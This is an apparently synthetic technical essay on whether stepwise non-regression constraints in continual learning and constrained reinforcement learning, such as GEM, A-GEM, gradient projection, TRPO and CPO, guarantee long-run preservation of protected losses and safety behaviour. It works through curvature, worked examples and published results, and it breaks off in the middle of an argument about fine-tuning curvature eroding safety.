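# Do stepwise non-regression constraints add up to long-run behavioral guarantees?

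## The argument that safe steps make a safe model

A non-regression constraint is a rule that a training algorithm applies to each update of a machine-learning model. The update may improve whatever the developer is currently working on, but it must not worsen a second quantity, called the protected loss, such as the error on tasks the model has already learned or the expected cost of unsafe actions. Methods with such a rule come from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, and from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. These methods all check one update at a time, but training involves thousands of updates, and the people who use the final model care about how it compares with the first. The argument that safe updates produce a safe final model is short and valid, but it depends on four premises that are much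 harder to secure.

### How training changes a model

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. In supervised learning, the developer supplies examples with correct answers, and a loss function measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one. Ideally, training would minimize the expected loss over every input the network will ever receive. Nobody knows the distribution of those inputs, so training instead minimizes the average loss over a finite set of examples, as Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022) explain in the primer *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*.

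It does so by following slopes. The gradient g of the loss is a list as long as θ that gives the slope of the loss along each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Calculating the gradient on all the data at every step would take too much compute, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small sample, called a mini-batch.

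The formula uses only the data in the mini-batch. But all of the network's abilities depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers the loss on new examples also changes parameters that older abilities rely on. Once the old data are no longer used in training, no term in the loss restores those parameters. Researchers call the resulting decline in older abilities catastrophic forgetting. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a small network on twenty versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with a different fixed shuffling of the pixels. Without any protection against forgetting, the network classified 78% of test digits correctly on the first version just after learning it, and 45% after training on nineteen versions. Its accuracy on the second version fell from 79% to 29%.

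Large language models show the same pattern. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, gave the chat model Llama3.1-8B-Instruct two stages of safety training. Its score on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 57 to nearly 100, while its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, fell from 67 to 43. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, examine damage in the opposite direction, where further training on harmless material, such as math tutoring, weakens a safety-tuned model's guardrails without anyone intending it.

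Reinforcement learning needs a few more terms. A policy π assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. For a walking robot the state consists of positions and velocities and the actions are joint torques; for a language model the state is a prompt and the action a response. Each action brings a reward r, and the expected return of a policy is the average total reward it collects,

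J(π) = E[r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …]

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One complication has no counterpart in supervised learning. The policy generates its own data, so changing the policy changes which states it visits, and data gathered with the old policy describe the new one only approximately. An estimate of the new policy's return made from such old data is a surrogate.

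How approximate it is depends on how far apart the two policies are. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities,

D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

which is zero when p and q agree and grows as they part. A cap on how far one update may move the policy, usually a cap on this number, defines a trust region.

### What three families of methods check

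Gradient projection, a technique from continual learning, is meant to keep new training from raising the loss on earlier tasks. The founding method, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), stores some examples from each finished task as reference data. At every update, it computes the gradient of the loss on each stored set and checks that the proposed step does not point uphill on any of them. This is a first-order test because it uses only the slope, not the loss after the step. If the step fails, GEM substitutes the nearest one that passes. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the computation by protecting only the average loss over all earlier tasks. Sun and colleagues apply the idea to the safety training of language models, where it protects general abilities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

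Trust-region methods protect the same quantity they try to improve. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) aims to ensure that no new policy has a lower expected return than the one before it, so the protected loss is the negative of expected return. At each update, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest surrogate return among those whose average KL divergence from the current policy stays below a cap, and it accepts the result without trying it out first. The cap was 0.01 in the paper's simulated walking and swimming tasks.

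*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) keeps the trust region and adds a separate cost, such as one point for every moment a robot spends in an unsafe state. The protected loss is the expected total cost, discounted like the return. Every update must keep a surrogate estimate of that cost under a fixed limit. This rule differs slightly from "never get worse", because a policy well below the limit may incur more cost after the next update as long as it stays under the limit. CPO uses a fixed baseline, whereas TRPO uses a moving one, comparing each policy with its immediate predecessor.

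### The inductive argument

Write L for the protected loss and θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ for the model at the start and after each of n updates. Suppose that no update raises L, so that L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) for every t. Then

L(θₙ) ≤ L(θₙ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ L(θ₁) ≤ L(θ₀)

and the final model is at least as good as the first, as far as L goes. The proof is induction in its plainest form. Before any update there is nothing to show. If L(θₜ) ≤ L(θ₀) holds after t updates, the next update gives L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) ≤ L(θ₀), so it holds after t + 1 as well. The argument makes no assumption about the size of the network, the shape of the loss or the number of updates. Given the supposition, a million updates are as safe as one.

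All three founding papers rely on this kind of reasoning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's problem, as stated, requires the algorithm to store a copy of the network from the end of the previous task and compare losses with it. They observe that the copy is unnecessary as long as no parameter update increases the loss on earlier tasks. By induction, it is enough to compare each model with the one before it. Schulman and colleagues write out the chain of inequalities for the return, in which each policy's return is at least as high as the previous policy's. In CPO, if the starting policy is under the limit and every update keeps it there, the final policy is under the limit too.

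The chain requires L to be the same quantity at every step. Suppose a method that protects the average loss on old tasks, such as A-GEM, has learned two tasks, with losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and is learning a third. The protected average is 0.4, so the loss on the first task can rise to 0.5 if the loss on the second falls to 0.3, and every check will pass. But during the second task, when the first was the only old one, the protected quantity was the first task's loss alone, which has since more than doubled. The inequalities were all true, but they were about different averages. GEM avoids this problem by giving each task its own constraint.

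### Four premises

The logic is sound, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt either that no update raises L or that L was the right thing to protect. In practice, every algorithm replaces the exact loss before and after each step with something that requires less computation, measured on a sample. The argument then depends on four conditions.

1. Passing the first-order test means that the protected loss does not rise over the actual step. The test reads the slope at the point of departure, but the step has a length, and the slope can change along the way. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato assume that the loss is close enough to a straight line over small steps. Springer and colleagues dispute that this protects a whole training run. In their analysis curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, bends later updates toward directions that matter for safety even when the first updates avoid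 them. Surrogates face the same difficulty, since they match the true return or cost only to first order around the old policy.

2. The algorithm measures the gradient correctly, and the optimizer applies the update that passed. A-GEM estimates its reference gradient from a random batch of stored examples. Sun and colleagues recompute theirs only every five steps in one setting and every thirty in another, so most of their updates face a slightly stale test. GEM used plain SGD, which moves the parameters exactly along the tested direction. Many popular optimizers rescale the gradient parameter by parameter, and if that happens after the test, the step that moves the model is not the step that passed.

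3. Small errors do not pile up. If every accepted update may still worsen the protected loss by a little, its slack, then n updates may worsen it by n times as much. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proves a bound on unintended changes to a model across successive updates, and the bound grows in proportion to their number. Such growth is more than a theoretical worry: in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), a model that kept learning through one shared set of adapter weights drifted further from its original state almost without a pause, from 45% to 97% on a measure taken on math.

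4. The protected loss on the reference data stands for the behavior wanted on later inputs. GEM's guarantee concerns the stored examples, which in the main experiments came to about 256 per task, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato assume that these represent the rest. Even a perfect sample would leave a gap, because a loss is a number and the developer wants conduct: refusing a dangerous request, say, or staying out of a forbidden area.

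Curvature, mismeasurement and accumulation can break the chain of inequalities, so that the loss at the end exceeds the loss at the start. If the reference data are poor, every inequality can hold while the model still loses the behavior, because the inequalities constrain something other than that behavior.

### Four strengths of claim

Descriptions of these methods often slide from one claim to a stronger one. It helps to keep four of them apart:

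- No increase to first order: the slope of the protected loss along the update is zero or negative.
- No increase over the actual step: L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ).
- Bounded loss after any number of steps: L(θₙ) ≤ B for every n, with B fixed in advance.
- Preserved behavior: on the inputs it will actually meet, the model still does what the developer wanted to keep.

Only one of these implications holds without further assumptions. If the loss never increases over an actual step, then by induction it never exceeds its starting value, L(θ₀). A first-order condition constrains only the slope at the start of each step, so it doesn't guarantee this bound. In a two-parameter example, the protected loss is x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. Training starts at distance 1 and takes steps of length 0.1, each at a right angle to the line from the origin to the current point. The slope in the direction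 of each step is zero at the start, so every step passes the first-order test. But by Pythagoras, each step adds 0.01 to the loss, so the loss doubles after a hundred steps.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato aim to keep the loss on each earlier task no higher than it was at the end of the previous task, but their algorithm, GEM, enforces the first-order test. They claim no increase only to first order, and write that an actual update which passes the test is "unlikely to increase the loss at previous tasks". A year later, Chaudhry and colleagues made a stronger claim about the same algorithm, writing that GEM "ensures that at every training step" the loss on each earlier task, as approximated by the stored examples, does not increase. They say only that their own A-GEM "tries to ensure" the same for the average loss over earlier tasks. Sun and colleagues return to the weaker wording and state that their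 result is local, covers only the chosen reference losses, and does not guarantee that all abilities survive.

Schulman and colleagues prove that an idealized version of TRPO, which uses the exact value of every action in every state, never lowers the expected return at any step. By induction, the expected return after any number of steps is at least what it was at the start. The practical version replaces several parts of the proof with approximations, and they report from experiments that it "tends to give monotonic improvement". *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that TRPO ensures each policy update improves performance, without mentioning the idealized version. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies the idealized version's theorem to agents built on language models.

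Achiam and colleagues make the strongest claim of the three, promising "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" and "guarantees about policy behavior all throughout training". Their theorem for CPO supports a claim of bounded loss. It limits how far the expected cost can exceed the constraint after an update, and because the excess is measured from a fixed limit, it does not grow with the number of updates. However, the theorem assumes exact expectations, while the working algorithm estimates them from samples. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm can take a bad step and exceed the limit, and they add a recovery rule for that case. "Behavior" is also too broad a term for what they bound, since a policy can keep its average over many episodes within the limit and still behave badly in some of them. On the strict reading, none of the founding papers proves that behavior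 is preserved.

*Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) bounds average forgetting over time and lets single updates break the constraint if later ones compensate. This bounds loss without relying on the inductive argument. It suits a developer who can tolerate temporary regressions during training better than one who may have to deploy the model at any moment.

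## Gradient projection in continual learning

In GEM, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave every finished task its own constraint. Let L_k(θ) be the average loss on the examples stored from task k. While the model learns task t, its training problem is to

minimize the loss on the current examples, subject to L_k(θ) ≤ L_k(θ_old) for every k < t

where θ_old stands for the parameters at the end of task t − 1. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had two simpler options. They could have trained on the stored examples together with the new ones, but they expected the network to overfit so small a set. They could also have forced the network to keep giving its old answers, but then it could never get better at old tasks. An inequality forbids the old loss to rise and allows it to fall.

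### From a limit on losses to a test on slopes

GEM enforces the limit through gradients, and this takes two assumptions. One is that each old loss is nearly linear over a single step. If the model moves from θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and g_k that of L_k, then

L_k(θ − ηg) = L_k(θ) − η⟨g, g_k⟩ + terms of order η²

The inner product ⟨g, g_k⟩ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when they point less than 90 degrees apart. GEM drops the terms of order η², which come from curvature. Under this approximation, the old loss does not rise as long as ⟨g, g_k⟩ ≥ 0.

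The other assumption is that the stored examples represent the rest of their task.

### The projection

When the new gradient fails the test for at least one old task, GEM looks for the nearest vector g̃ that passes all of them:

minimize ½‖g̃ − g‖², subject to ⟨g̃, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every k < t

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It has one unknown for every parameter of the network, which came to 1,109,240 in the larger of the original experiments. The dual problem is far smaller. To derive it, attach a multiplier v_k ≥ 0 to each constraint and form the Lagrangian

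½‖g̃ − g‖² − Σₖ vₖ⟨g̃, gₖ⟩

Setting its derivative with respect to g̃ to zero gives the form of the answer,

g̃ = g + Σₖ vₖ gₖ

and putting this back into the Lagrangian leaves a problem in the multipliers alone:

minimize ½‖g + Σₖ vₖ gₖ‖², subject to vₖ ≥ 0

There is now one unknown per old task, so at most 19 in a sequence of 20 tasks. The corrected update is the new task's gradient plus just enough of the old tasks' gradients to stop the conflict. (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's printed formula has a stray minus sign, which would reverse the constraints.)

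A small example has two parameters and one old task. Let g = (2, 1) and g₁ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the step fails. The multiplier that solves the dual is v₁ = 1/2, and the corrected update is

g̃ = (2, 1) + ½(−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

The corrected gradient has zero inner product with g₁. To first order, at a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would have lowered the new loss by 0.5 and raised the old loss by 0.1. The corrected step lowers the new loss by 0.45 and leaves the old loss unchanged.

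A projection always lands on the boundary of the permitted region, where the slope of at least one old loss along the update is exactly zero. That task has no safety margin, so the neglected terms of order η² determine whether its loss goes up or down. Chaudhry and colleagues found that, as tasks accumulated, the new gradient failed GEM's test at almost every update, so it had to be projected.

### What the original experiments found

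Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on three sequences of 20 tasks. The first uses the pixel-shuffled digits on which the unprotected network forgot so much. The second, MNIST Rotations, rotates the digits by a different angle between 0 and 180 degrees for each task. The third, built from the CIFAR-100 collection of small photographs, introduces five new classes with each task. Each digit task had 1,000 training examples, and each photograph task had 2,500. In the main experiments, the network saw every example once, in mini-batches of ten, so a digit task lasted only 100 updates.

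They measure forgetting by backward transfer, which is the test accuracy on a task at the end of the sequence minus the accuracy just after the network learned that task, averaged over every task but the last. A negative value means forgetting. On MNIST Rotations they also varied the number of epochs, or passes through each task's data. The table gives final average accuracy followed by backward transfer. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the methods they compared, penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for old tasks.

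| Epochs per task | GEM | EWC | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 / +0.05 | 0.55 / −0.19 | 0.53 / −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.88 / +0.02 | 0.59 / −0.17 | 0.49 / −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.89 / −0.02 | 0.61 / −0.11 | 0.43 / −0.40 |

GEM did very well by the standards of continual learning. With five epochs of training, it was as accurate as a network trained on all 20 tasks shuffled together. But its backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on old tasks after the network had just learned them, fell as the number of updates grew. It was +5 percentage points with one epoch (about 2,000 updates) and −2 points with five (about 10,000), even though GEM applied its test at every update.

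The drop has several possible causes, which test accuracy alone cannot distinguish. Accuracy just after learning, calculated from the two numbers in each cell, rose from about 0.81 at one epoch to 0.91 at five, so it had less room to improve afterward and further to fall. The steps may also have been too long for the linear approximation to hold, or the stored examples may have represented their tasks poorly.

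Chaudhry and colleagues came closer to separating them by also measuring accuracy on the stored examples. On Split CIFAR, a similar sequence of photograph tasks, GEM's worst drop on any single task was 5 points on the stored examples, even though the constraints covered them, and 14 points on test images. GEM still reduced average forgetting from 25 points without protection to 6 on Split CIFAR, and from 51 to 6 on permuted digits.

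### One constraint for all old tasks

GEM must compute a gradient for every old task at every update. Chaudhry and colleagues' A-GEM computes one, g_ref, on a random batch drawn from all the stored examples. If ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is negative, the update becomes

g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ⟨g_ref, g_ref⟩) g_ref

which is the solution of GEM's dual problem for a single constraint, so the algorithm needs no solver. Chaudhry and colleagues describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster than GEM. Their own timings show a smaller gain: 477 seconds of training instead of 3,442 on digits, and 449 instead of 5,238 on photographs, or roughly 7 and 12 times faster.

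A-GEM can accept a step that raises the loss on one old task if the losses on others fall enough. If the example above includes a second old task with gradient g₂ = (3, 1), the average of the two old gradients is (1, 1). Its inner product with g = (2, 1) is 3, so A-GEM accepts the original step. The first old task's loss rises by 0.1, the second's falls by 0.7, and the average falls by 0.3. GEM would still change the step to (1.5, 1.5). On Split CIFAR's stored examples, A-GEM's worst drop on a single task was 15 points, three times GEM's. On test images, the worst drop was 15 points for A-GEM and 14 for GEM, so most of GEM's advantage for the worst-affected task did not carry over to new data.

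### Adding a margin

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato added a small constant to the projection's multipliers, 0.5 in all their experiments, and report that this favored improvement on old tasks. In the example with one old task, the constant raises v₁ from 0.5 to 1 and changes the update to (1, 2), which lowers the old loss by 0.1 to first order.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*, call this constant the memory strength and describe the implementation differently, as requiring every multiplier to be at least the constant. In the example, v₁ is already 0.5, so a minimum of 0.5 changes nothing and the old loss stays flat. In general, a minimum creates a margin only for tasks whose multiplier ends exactly at the minimum. A task that conflicts strongly enough with the new one to need a larger multiplier still has a slope of zero.

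Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of a margin to the limited memory. They prove that, with high probability, the inner product with a task's true gradient is at least the inner product measured on the stored examples minus an error term. Part of this error shrinks as the memory grows. A margin larger than the error would extend the first-order guarantee to the whole task. In their tests, memory strength raised final accuracy by 1.85 points on permuted digits and 1.55 on rotated ones.

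A margin can also be an explicit part of the rule. *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) modifies A-GEM by scaling both gradients to length 1 and requiring their inner product to be at least ε, a number between 0 and 1. Although the constraint is called soft, a positive ε makes it stricter than A-GEM's, because the old loss must fall to first order. The best ε was about 0.07 on permuted digits and 0.5 on Split CIFAR, so a developer would have to tune the margin for each problem.

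### Finer constraints

Liu and colleagues' own method, modular GEM (mGEM), splits each constraint into several. One version divides the network's parameters into groups and applies the test to each group; another divides the stored examples. An update that passes all the smaller tests also passes the original one, because the original inner product is the sum or average of the smaller ones, but an update can pass the original test and still fail a smaller one. If each of the two parameters in the example forms its own group, the update (1.5, 1.5) fails because its first entry raises the old loss, even though the second entry offsets the increase. The permitted update nearest the unprojected one is (0, 1). It lowers both losses by 0.1, whereas GEM would have lowered the new loss by 0.45.

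On Liu and colleagues' version of Split CIFAR, combining both kinds of split raised accuracy from 73.6% to 75.5% and moved backward transfer from −1.4 points to +0.3, which is not clearly different from zero given the reported spread. Dividing the memory in three worked less well than dividing it in two, probably because it left too little room for the new task. The method also had trouble with larger changes of material. On DomainNet, where a network might learn to classify photographs and then sketches, backward transfer was −10.9 points without protection, −7.4 with GEM and −5.9 with the combined method, so more than half of the forgetting remained even under this strictest rule.

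All these rules test the slopes of the old losses without accounting for how high those losses already are. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that GEM and A-GEM always give the new task's gradient a weight of 1, however the losses change. If an old loss has risen gradually over many updates, the test makes no extra correction to bring it back down. One of the paper's alternatives weights the stored examples' gradient by the ratio of the old loss to the new, so the correction strengthens as forgetting worsens. Another, which uses the losses to choose the angle of the update, reached 66% on Split CIFAR, where Chaudhry and colleagues had reported 62% for A-GEM.

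### GEM for language-model adapters

Storing full gradients for every old task takes too much memory when a model has billions of parameters. Tekmen, Yin and Tong therefore apply GEM only to low-rank adapters in *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (2026). These adapters are small trainable matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. By the chain rule, an adapter step that passes GEM's test also passes it in the full model, to first order. The paper's method, I-GEM, replaces the exact solver with a few steps of gradient descent on the multipliers, setting any negative multiplier to zero after each step.

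Tekmen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, on three news-classification tasks with different mixes of topics. Averaged over five runs, I-GEM reached 77.41% accuracy, GEM 77.45% and A-GEM 76.01%. The standard deviation between runs was about 3 points for I-GEM and GEM and 2 for A-GEM, larger than the gaps between the methods. I-GEM cut the average time per projection from 1.96 seconds to 0.002, which shows that projection can be fast enough for language models. All three methods had a backward transfer of about −0.10, so accuracy on old tasks fell by around 10 points in a sequence of only three tasks. The experiment did not include an unprotected model, so we can't tell how much forgetting the constraints prevented.

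### Orthogonality instead of an inequality

Another group of methods requires updates to be orthogonal to directions that matter for old tasks, so the inner product must be zero rather than merely non-negative. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store gradients instead of examples. They use gradients of the network's outputs because the gradient of a loss carries little information once the network fits an example well. At an exact minimum of the old loss, the loss gradient is zero, so every update passes GEM's test.

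When a task ends, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) computes the output gradients for a sample of its examples and turns them into a set of mutually perpendicular vectors v₁, v₂, … Later updates lose their component along each one:

g̃ = g − Σᵢ (⟨g, vᵢ⟩ / ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩) vᵢ

The network's outputs on the sampled examples stay the same to first order. But the stored gradients were computed at the end of the old task, and they become less accurate as the parameters change. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates hurt OGD for this reason, and that all the methods they tried failed badly on very dissimilar tasks, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

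Their comparisons gave mixed results for orthogonality. After five tasks that each covered two digits, OGD still classified 98.6% of the first task's images correctly, compared with 92.9% for A-GEM. After five permutation tasks, A-GEM did better, with 85.5% against 79.5%. Both methods stored 200 items per task, but OGD's items were much larger. Each was a gradient with one number per parameter, about 90,000 in this network, while A-GEM stored digit images of 784 numbers each. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that OGD's computation per update also grows with the number of stored gradients times the number of parameters.

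Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found a more compact description of what to protect. A layer of a network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and the gradient for W is made up of multiples of x. After each task, gradient projection memory (GPM) passes a random sample of examples through the network and records the inputs that each layer receives. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, then gives a small basis M that captures a chosen share of their total size. For a fully connected layer, later gradients G become

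G̃ = G − G M Mᵀ

which removes everything along the stored directions.

Unlike GEM's test, GPM's projection can guarantee that old outputs do not change. If M completely covers an old input x, then G̃x = 0, so the update leaves the layer's output for x the same. Because Wx is linear in W, this holds for a step of any length and for the sum of any number of steps, regardless of curvature. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) proves it for a whole task's worth of updates. If the first layer's output does not change, the second layer receives the same input as before, and the argument repeats up to the final output. In practice, GPM works from a sample and keeps only the main directions, so old outputs can still change through the directions it leaves out.

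Orthogonal projection protects old tasks by keeping their outputs fixed, which also prevents those outputs from improving. GEM allows an update that lowers an old task's loss, whereas an orthogonal method removes the helpful component of the update along with the harmful one. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) makes this objection and adds that orthogonal methods struggle or break down when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. Learning the new task then requires many of the directions already reserved for old tasks.

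The free directions also run out. In the two-parameter example, only the zero update is orthogonal to both (−1, 1) and (3, 1), so learning stops after two tasks, while GEM can still take the step (1.5, 1.5). Real networks have more directions, but GPM adds new ones to M after each task and never removes any. A layer with 100 inputs has 100 directions, so if every task added ten, the layer could learn nothing after the tenth task. OGD works in the much larger space of all the parameters. With 200 gradients per task, the digit network above would run out of directions after about 450 tasks at the earliest, and storage would become a problem long before that.

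*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) argues that forbidding all movement along the stored directions restricts new learning too much. It instead shrinks the gradient along each one, and shrinks it more for directions that are more important to old tasks. This leaves more room to learn new tasks, but each step can again change outputs on old tasks.

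## Finite steps and curvature

How far a model can safely move in one step depends on curvature, which enters through the η² term that GEM drops.

### The longest safe step

Let h be the gradient of the protected loss L, and let the optimizer move the model from θ to θ − ηu, where u is the update direction after any projection. To second order,

L(θ − ηu) ≈ L(θ) − η⟨u, h⟩ + (η²/2) uᵀHu

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and uᵀHu / ‖u‖² is the curvature of L along u. If this curvature is at most β everywhere along the step, then

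L(θ − ηu) ≤ L(θ) − η⟨u, h⟩ + (β/2) η²‖u‖²

The benefit of moving downhill grows with η and the possible cost of curvature with η², so a long enough step can always undo the benefit. The bound rules out an increase as long as

η ≤ 2⟨u, h⟩ / (β‖u‖²)

β alone cannot guarantee that any step longer than this limit is safe. If the optimizer follows the protected gradient, so that u = h, the limit is 2/β, the textbook step-size limit for gradient descent to lower a loss. For other directions, the limit shrinks as the angle between u and h approaches 90 degrees or as h becomes small compared with u.

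After a projection, the angle is exactly 90 degrees for at least one old task, so the safe step for that task is zero. If the curvature along u is positive, every short step raises that task's loss a little.

In the last section's example, GEM changed the update (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) because the original conflicted with the old loss's gradient, (−1, 1). Suppose the old loss has curvature 1 in every direction and the learning rate is 0.1. The original step raises the old loss by 0.125, and the projected step still raises it by 0.0225. With the added margin, the update was (1, 2), which has an inner product of 1 with the old gradient and doesn't raise the old loss at learning rates up to 0.4. If the curvature is 10, that limit drops to 0.04, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the old loss even with the margin.

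### At a minimum of the old loss

The safe step is also zero at a minimum of the protected loss, where h = 0 and every update passes the first-order test. Forgetting then depends on curvature. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) approximates the forgetting caused by a total displacement Δ from such a minimum as ½ΔᵀHΔ. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) concludes that, where this approximation is accurate, updates must follow directions in which the old losses are flat.

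If the algorithm recomputes h at every update, the free pass lasts for only one step. After a displacement d from the minimum, the gradient is about Hd, and a further displacement Δ changes the old loss by

dᵀHΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

*Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) derives the same cross-term, dᵀHΔ, for displacements over whole tasks. If the first-order test uses a freshly computed gradient, the cross-term cannot be positive, and only the latest step itself can add to the loss.

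That harm would usually be tiny if new updates pointed in random directions, because most directions in a large network are nearly flat. But Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that new updates fall disproportionately along the sharp ones. In networks without protection against forgetting, nearly 10% of an update, measured by squared length, lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions of the old loss. As a result, an update caused roughly a thousand times as much forgetting as a random displacement of the same length. First-order estimates missed most of the forgetting or predicted an improvement, while second-order estimates captured its early rise.

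The effect appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. Peng and colleagues attribute it to the weight matrices, which transmit mainly a few directions after training on the old task. Both the new gradient and the old loss's curvature depend on these matrices. The researchers' proof covers only the first step of new training in networks without nonlinearities. Gradient projection reduced the measured alignment from around 1,000 times the random level to around 100 times.

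### Shorter steps reduce the total error

The circle example from the opening section shows how these small increases in loss add up. Halving its loss gives L = ½(x² + y²), which starts at 0.50 and has curvature 1 in every direction. Each step is perpendicular to the current gradient, as a projected step would be, so a step of length s adds s²/2 to the loss.

| Step length | Number of steps | Final loss |
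|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.515 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 0.5015 |

The model travels a total distance of 3 in every row, but steps a tenth as long cause a tenth of the increase. The same holds for any loss with curvature at most β. A step of length s that passes the test raises the loss by at most βs²/2. Covering a total distance S takes S/s steps, so the total increase is at most

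βSs/2

A developer can make the error over a given distance as small as desired by taking shorter steps, but this requires more updates.

This result requires an exact gradient, recomputed before every step. If the algorithm in the example kept using its first gradient, the model would move in a straight line and finish with a loss of 5, however short its steps. Recomputing the gradient every five steps of length 0.1 gives a final loss of 1.25, and the loss increases five times as much as it does with a fresh gradient at each step. Sun and colleagues refresh their reference directions only periodically, so they describe their projected steps as orthogonal up to refresh lag and gradient noise.

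### How long real training steps are

Developers choose learning rates that make training fast and stable, and these are often close to the limit. When gradient descent uses the full training set and a fixed learning rate η, the largest curvature of the training loss tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η. It then stays there while the loss oscillates over short spans and falls over longer ones, as *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues named this the edge of stability in 2021, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites a dozen other studies that observed it. At a curvature of 2/η, the learning rate equals the longest safe step for u = h. Much of training therefore takes place where theory cannot guarantee that the next step lowers even the training loss.

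Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the same behavior in language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for negative curvature, and simulated training on it at various learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation diverged at a learning rate close to the one actually used. In one example, it was stable at the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Training moved away from the edge of stability when the learning rate fell far enough or the batches were small enough.

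These results concern the training loss, but an old task's loss was once the training loss. Suppose the model learned the old task at the edge of stability with learning rate η and now starts a new task at the same rate. The old loss may still have a curvature of about 2/η in its sharpest direction. A step −ηu along that direction raises the old loss by

½ · η² · (2/η) · ‖u‖² = η‖u‖²

which is also the first-order improvement in the new loss from an unprojected step of the same size. In this worst case, the term that GEM drops is as large as the gain from the step. If the new learning rate is a tenth of the old one, the damage is a tenth of the gain. Fine-tuning often uses lower rates and smaller batches than pretraining, so its steps may be safer in this respect, though Cai and colleagues did not measure the curvature of a protected loss.

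### When curvature steers the whole run

Shorter steps help against curvature in the protected loss, but they do not solve a problem that Springer and colleagues describe. That problem comes from curvature in the new task's loss, and it arises even in gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely short steps.

If a safety skill is measured by the average log-probability that the model assigns to approved responses, and the aligned model is already optimal, then the slope of the safety loss is zero and a small displacement Δ causes damage of about ½ΔᵀFΔ. F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of products of log-probability gradients, which under this assumption equals the Hessian of the safety loss. If only d of the model's n directions are sharp, then on average a fraction d/n of a random update's squared length lies in them. With 100 sharp directions and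 a billion parameters, that fraction is one ten-millionth, so harmless fine-tuning should hardly affect safety.

Springer and colleagues argue that real fine-tuning breaks this expectation under three conditions, where g is the fine-tuning gradient, ∇g its matrix of derivatives, and P the projection onto the sensitive directions:

1. Safety depends mostly on a few sharp directions. The d largest eigenvalues of F, which give the curvature along those directions, are at least λ, and the others add up to at most ε.
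2. Fine-tuning initially avoids them, so that ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. The fine-tuning loss curves toward them, so that ‖F^(1/2) P∇g g‖ ≥ γ.

After a short time t, gradient flow has displaced the model by

−t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + terms of order t³

The second condition keeps the component of −tg along the sensitive directions small, but the third makes the t² term produce movement along them. Safety loss grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with the fourth power of time.

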